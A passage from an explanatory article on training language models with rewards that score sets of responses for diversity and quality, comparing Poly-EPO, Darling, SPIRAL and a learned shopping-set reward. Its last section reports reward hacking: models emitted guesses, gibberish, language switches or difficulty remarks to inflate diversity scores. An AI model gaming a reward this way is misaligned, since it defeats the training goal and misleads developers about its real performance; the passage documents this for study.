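| Go to an object | 73.4% | 80.2% | 41.3% | 60.6% |
| Pick up an object | 56.0% | 63.2% | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| Sequence of instructions | 47.8% | 47.0% | 26.2% | 30.6% |
| Hardest mixed tasks | 38.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% | 34.3% |
| Four rooms | 92.6% | 92.4% | 82.7% | 88.7% |

All five tasks show a gain from new positions, where the usual route may not work, but two show none from familiar positions. To collect several continuations, the method has to restart the simulation from the middle of an attempt, which is impossible in many real settings. This is not a problem for language models, because a developer can sample the same prompt as often as needed.

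*Poly-EPO* uses the objective to train the language model Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems. A second language model sorts the eight solutions into clusters by method, and a subset's diversity is its number of clusters divided by four. The main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. On some tests it was up to 20% higher than with standard training. Models trained with ordinary GRPO did worse than the untrained model with about 32 or more attempts, because they kept repeating the same attempt.

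The most useful comparison is with a version of GRPO that used the same clusters but gave each response its own bonus for belonging to a small one. This version also fell behind the untrained model at 32 attempts, which suggests that identifying similar responses is not enough and that scoring them as a set helps. The test is imperfect because this version added the bonus to the reward, while the polychromic objective multiplies. On two artificial tasks with unlimited correct methods, the set-trained model found more than five times as many methods as GRPO, which converged on one.

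### Darling

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler method called Darling. It rewards each response by multiplying its quality by the share of the other responses that differ from it. Each reward therefore depends on the rest of the group, but the set itself gets no score.

In the small case, each copy differs from one of the two other responses and gets 1 × 1/2 = 0.5. The different idea gets 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so Darling also scores it above the copies. But it would score below them if its quality were under 0.5, and a wrong answer with quality 0 would get 0 however different it was. For answers that people will read, this seems a more sensible rule than the polychromic one. The *Poly-EPO* experiments did not include Darling, so they don't show which method trains better models.

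Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the models' answers on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions, and how many distinct answers the models gave on NoveltyBench, a test of variety.

| Model and training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| 8B, GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
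| 8B, Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| 70B, untrained | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| 70B, GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| 70B, Darling | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Ordinary training removed more than half of the smaller model's variety, while Darling preserved all of it and improved quality. On competition mathematics, Darling's success rate was higher than GRPO's by 3.5 points for a 4B model and 1.9 points for a 14B model. With 128 attempts, the gains were 7.6 and 10.2 points. On a set of hard prompts, however, the 8B model did slightly worse with Darling than with GRPO (31.1% against 33.9%), a difference close to the margin of error.

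Li and colleagues did not need to multiply quality by diversity. When they put the two on a common scale and added them instead, the win rate was 53.2% and the number of distinct answers was 5.23. Multiplying also requires scores with a meaningful zero, which reward models trained on comparisons don't produce. For example, halving a score of −2 to penalize a duplicate response raises it to −1.

### Scoring a set by what it produces

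A designer can avoid choosing a measure of diversity if the set is used in a later task, because the results of that task can supply the score. *SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write several attempts at a mathematics problem and then combine them into a final solution. A set's score is the share of its combined solutions that are correct, and the credit rule is the same as before. A wrong attempt gets positive credit if it contains a step that the final solution needs, so the score can capture complements that counting clusters would miss.

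With the same training compute, the resulting model did up to 15% better than one trained with GRPO when both combined their own attempts. Part of this gain comes from practice, since GRPO never trained its model to combine attempts. But the model also did better without combining, and on some tests it needed up to 11 times fewer independent attempts to reach the same pass@k. This approach requires a final result that someone can check, which a list of gift ideas doesn't have.

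### Learning a set score from shopping records

Aouali and colleagues learned their set-level reward from what people bought or rated highly. They took groups of three to seven products that one customer had chosen within a week. They then used a language model to discard groups with no common purpose and write a shopping request for each remaining group. They trained the reward model to score the real group above an altered group, or above the same group paired with the wrong request.

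They then trained a shopping agent, based on Qwen3-8B, using either this reward or direct recovery, which is the share of the customer's actual products that the agent recommended. The table shows recovery on new requests.

| Training reward | Clothing | Musical instruments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11% | 6.07% |
| Direct recovery | 1.30% | 10.40% |
| Learned set reward | 1.95% | 9.00% |

The learned reward did better than direct recovery on clothing and worse on instruments. Direct recovery is a sum over items, because each correct product adds the same amount whatever else is in the set. It is also much sparser than the learned reward. Suppose each set has five products and hits are independent. On clothing, an untrained agent that finds 1.11% of the correct products gets no hits in any of its four attempts at a request about 80% of the time, which leaves GRPO with no differences to learn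 from. On instruments, this happens only about 29% of the time. The learned reward gives every valid set a graded score, so it may have helped on clothing by providing a signal more often, rather than by scoring items jointly.

Another result supports this explanation. An agent trained on instruments with direct recovery also reached 1.95% on clothing, without any training on clothing or any joint score. Isolating the effect of joint scoring would require a second reward model, trained on the same records, that scores products one at a time and adds the scores.

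It is also unclear how well the learned reward captures complementarity between products. A model can often recognise a mismatched request or a swapped-in product by checking each product against the request, without considering how the products go together. Shopping records also reflect what the shop displayed and what was popular, as well as what goes together.

### Diversity chosen by the designer and substitution learned from people

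Counting clusters treats responses in the same cluster as perfect substitutes and gives every new cluster equal value. People may disagree with both assumptions. Someone looking for a present may welcome eight ideas but value the eighth much less than the second. Someone who asks for the dose of a medicine wants one answer, and a second, different dose would only worry them.

For ordinary prompts, Darling's measure uses a classifier trained on human labels of whether two responses are equivalent. For mathematics, a language model supplied the labels. These labels identify duplicates but don't measure how much a second, different answer is worth. The interaction I from the four-version test would measure that.

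Few existing datasets allow training on scores for whole sets. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides 31,250 human judgments of answers to open-ended questions, but people rated the answers one at a time or compared them in pairs. The researchers had also grouped similar answers and kept one from each group, so the raters had few near-duplicates to judge.

None of the training methods above used human ratings of whole sets, so their results don't show whether such ratings would improve a reward. The closest evidence is the small improvement from best-of-three choices in the sushi survey, where people chose one item rather than judging the set. To test this directly, a developer could give two groups of raters the same number of hours, one to rate single responses and the other to rate sets. The developer would then train a reward on each group's ratings and ask new people which of the resulting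 sets they prefer.

### What set-level labels cost

Eight responses form 70 subsets of four, so a rater who scored every subset would have to read 280 responses, counting repeats. *Poly-EPO* avoids this by having a language model sort the eight responses into clusters once, then calculating every set's score from those clusters. This takes so little work only because the designer has already decided how the clusters determine a set's value.

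Long responses are awkward even to display together. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), annotators saw seven answers to a question and had to slide across the screen to read them. They then scored each answer separately and ranked all seven, but did not score the set as a whole.

People are inconsistent even when they compare only two responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If we ignore ties, people who report their settled preference 80% of the time would make the same choice twice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Sets may be harder to judge consistently because a rater has more to keep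 in mind, but this is an open question.

A set's score also doesn't show which response raised or lowered it. If one response in a set of four improves by 4 points and the responses don't interact, the set's average rises by only 1 point. If set ratings are as noisy as single-response ratings, detecting the improvement takes 16 times as many set ratings as single-response ratings, although each set rating also carries information about the other three responses. Rating sets is therefore a poor use of raters' time unless the developer expects strong interactions.

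### New ways to game the score

Rewarding a model for varied responses can encourage useless variation. During training with *Poly-EPO*, models sometimes guessed an answer without any reasoning or wrote unintelligible text, which the judge could count as a new method. The researchers told the judge to put all such responses in one cluster that added nothing to diversity. This fix only covers the kinds of useless response that the designer has already noticed.

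Simple measures are easier to exploit. Li and colleagues replaced their classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appeared in no other response. On mathematics, the model learned to switch languages or add remarks about how hard the problem was. Its success rate was 22.5%, below the 23.4% of ordinary GRPO and well below the 26.9% that Darling achieved with its classifier.

Learned set scores also have weaknesses. After training on clothing with the learned reward, the agent produced invalid reports 4.85% of the time, compared with 0.05% after training on direct recovery, even though both rewards penalised invalid reports. The reward model of Aouali and colleagues also takes the products as a list, so reordering a set can change its score, and an agent might learn to raise its reward this way. A developer can check for this by shuffling each set and scoring it again.
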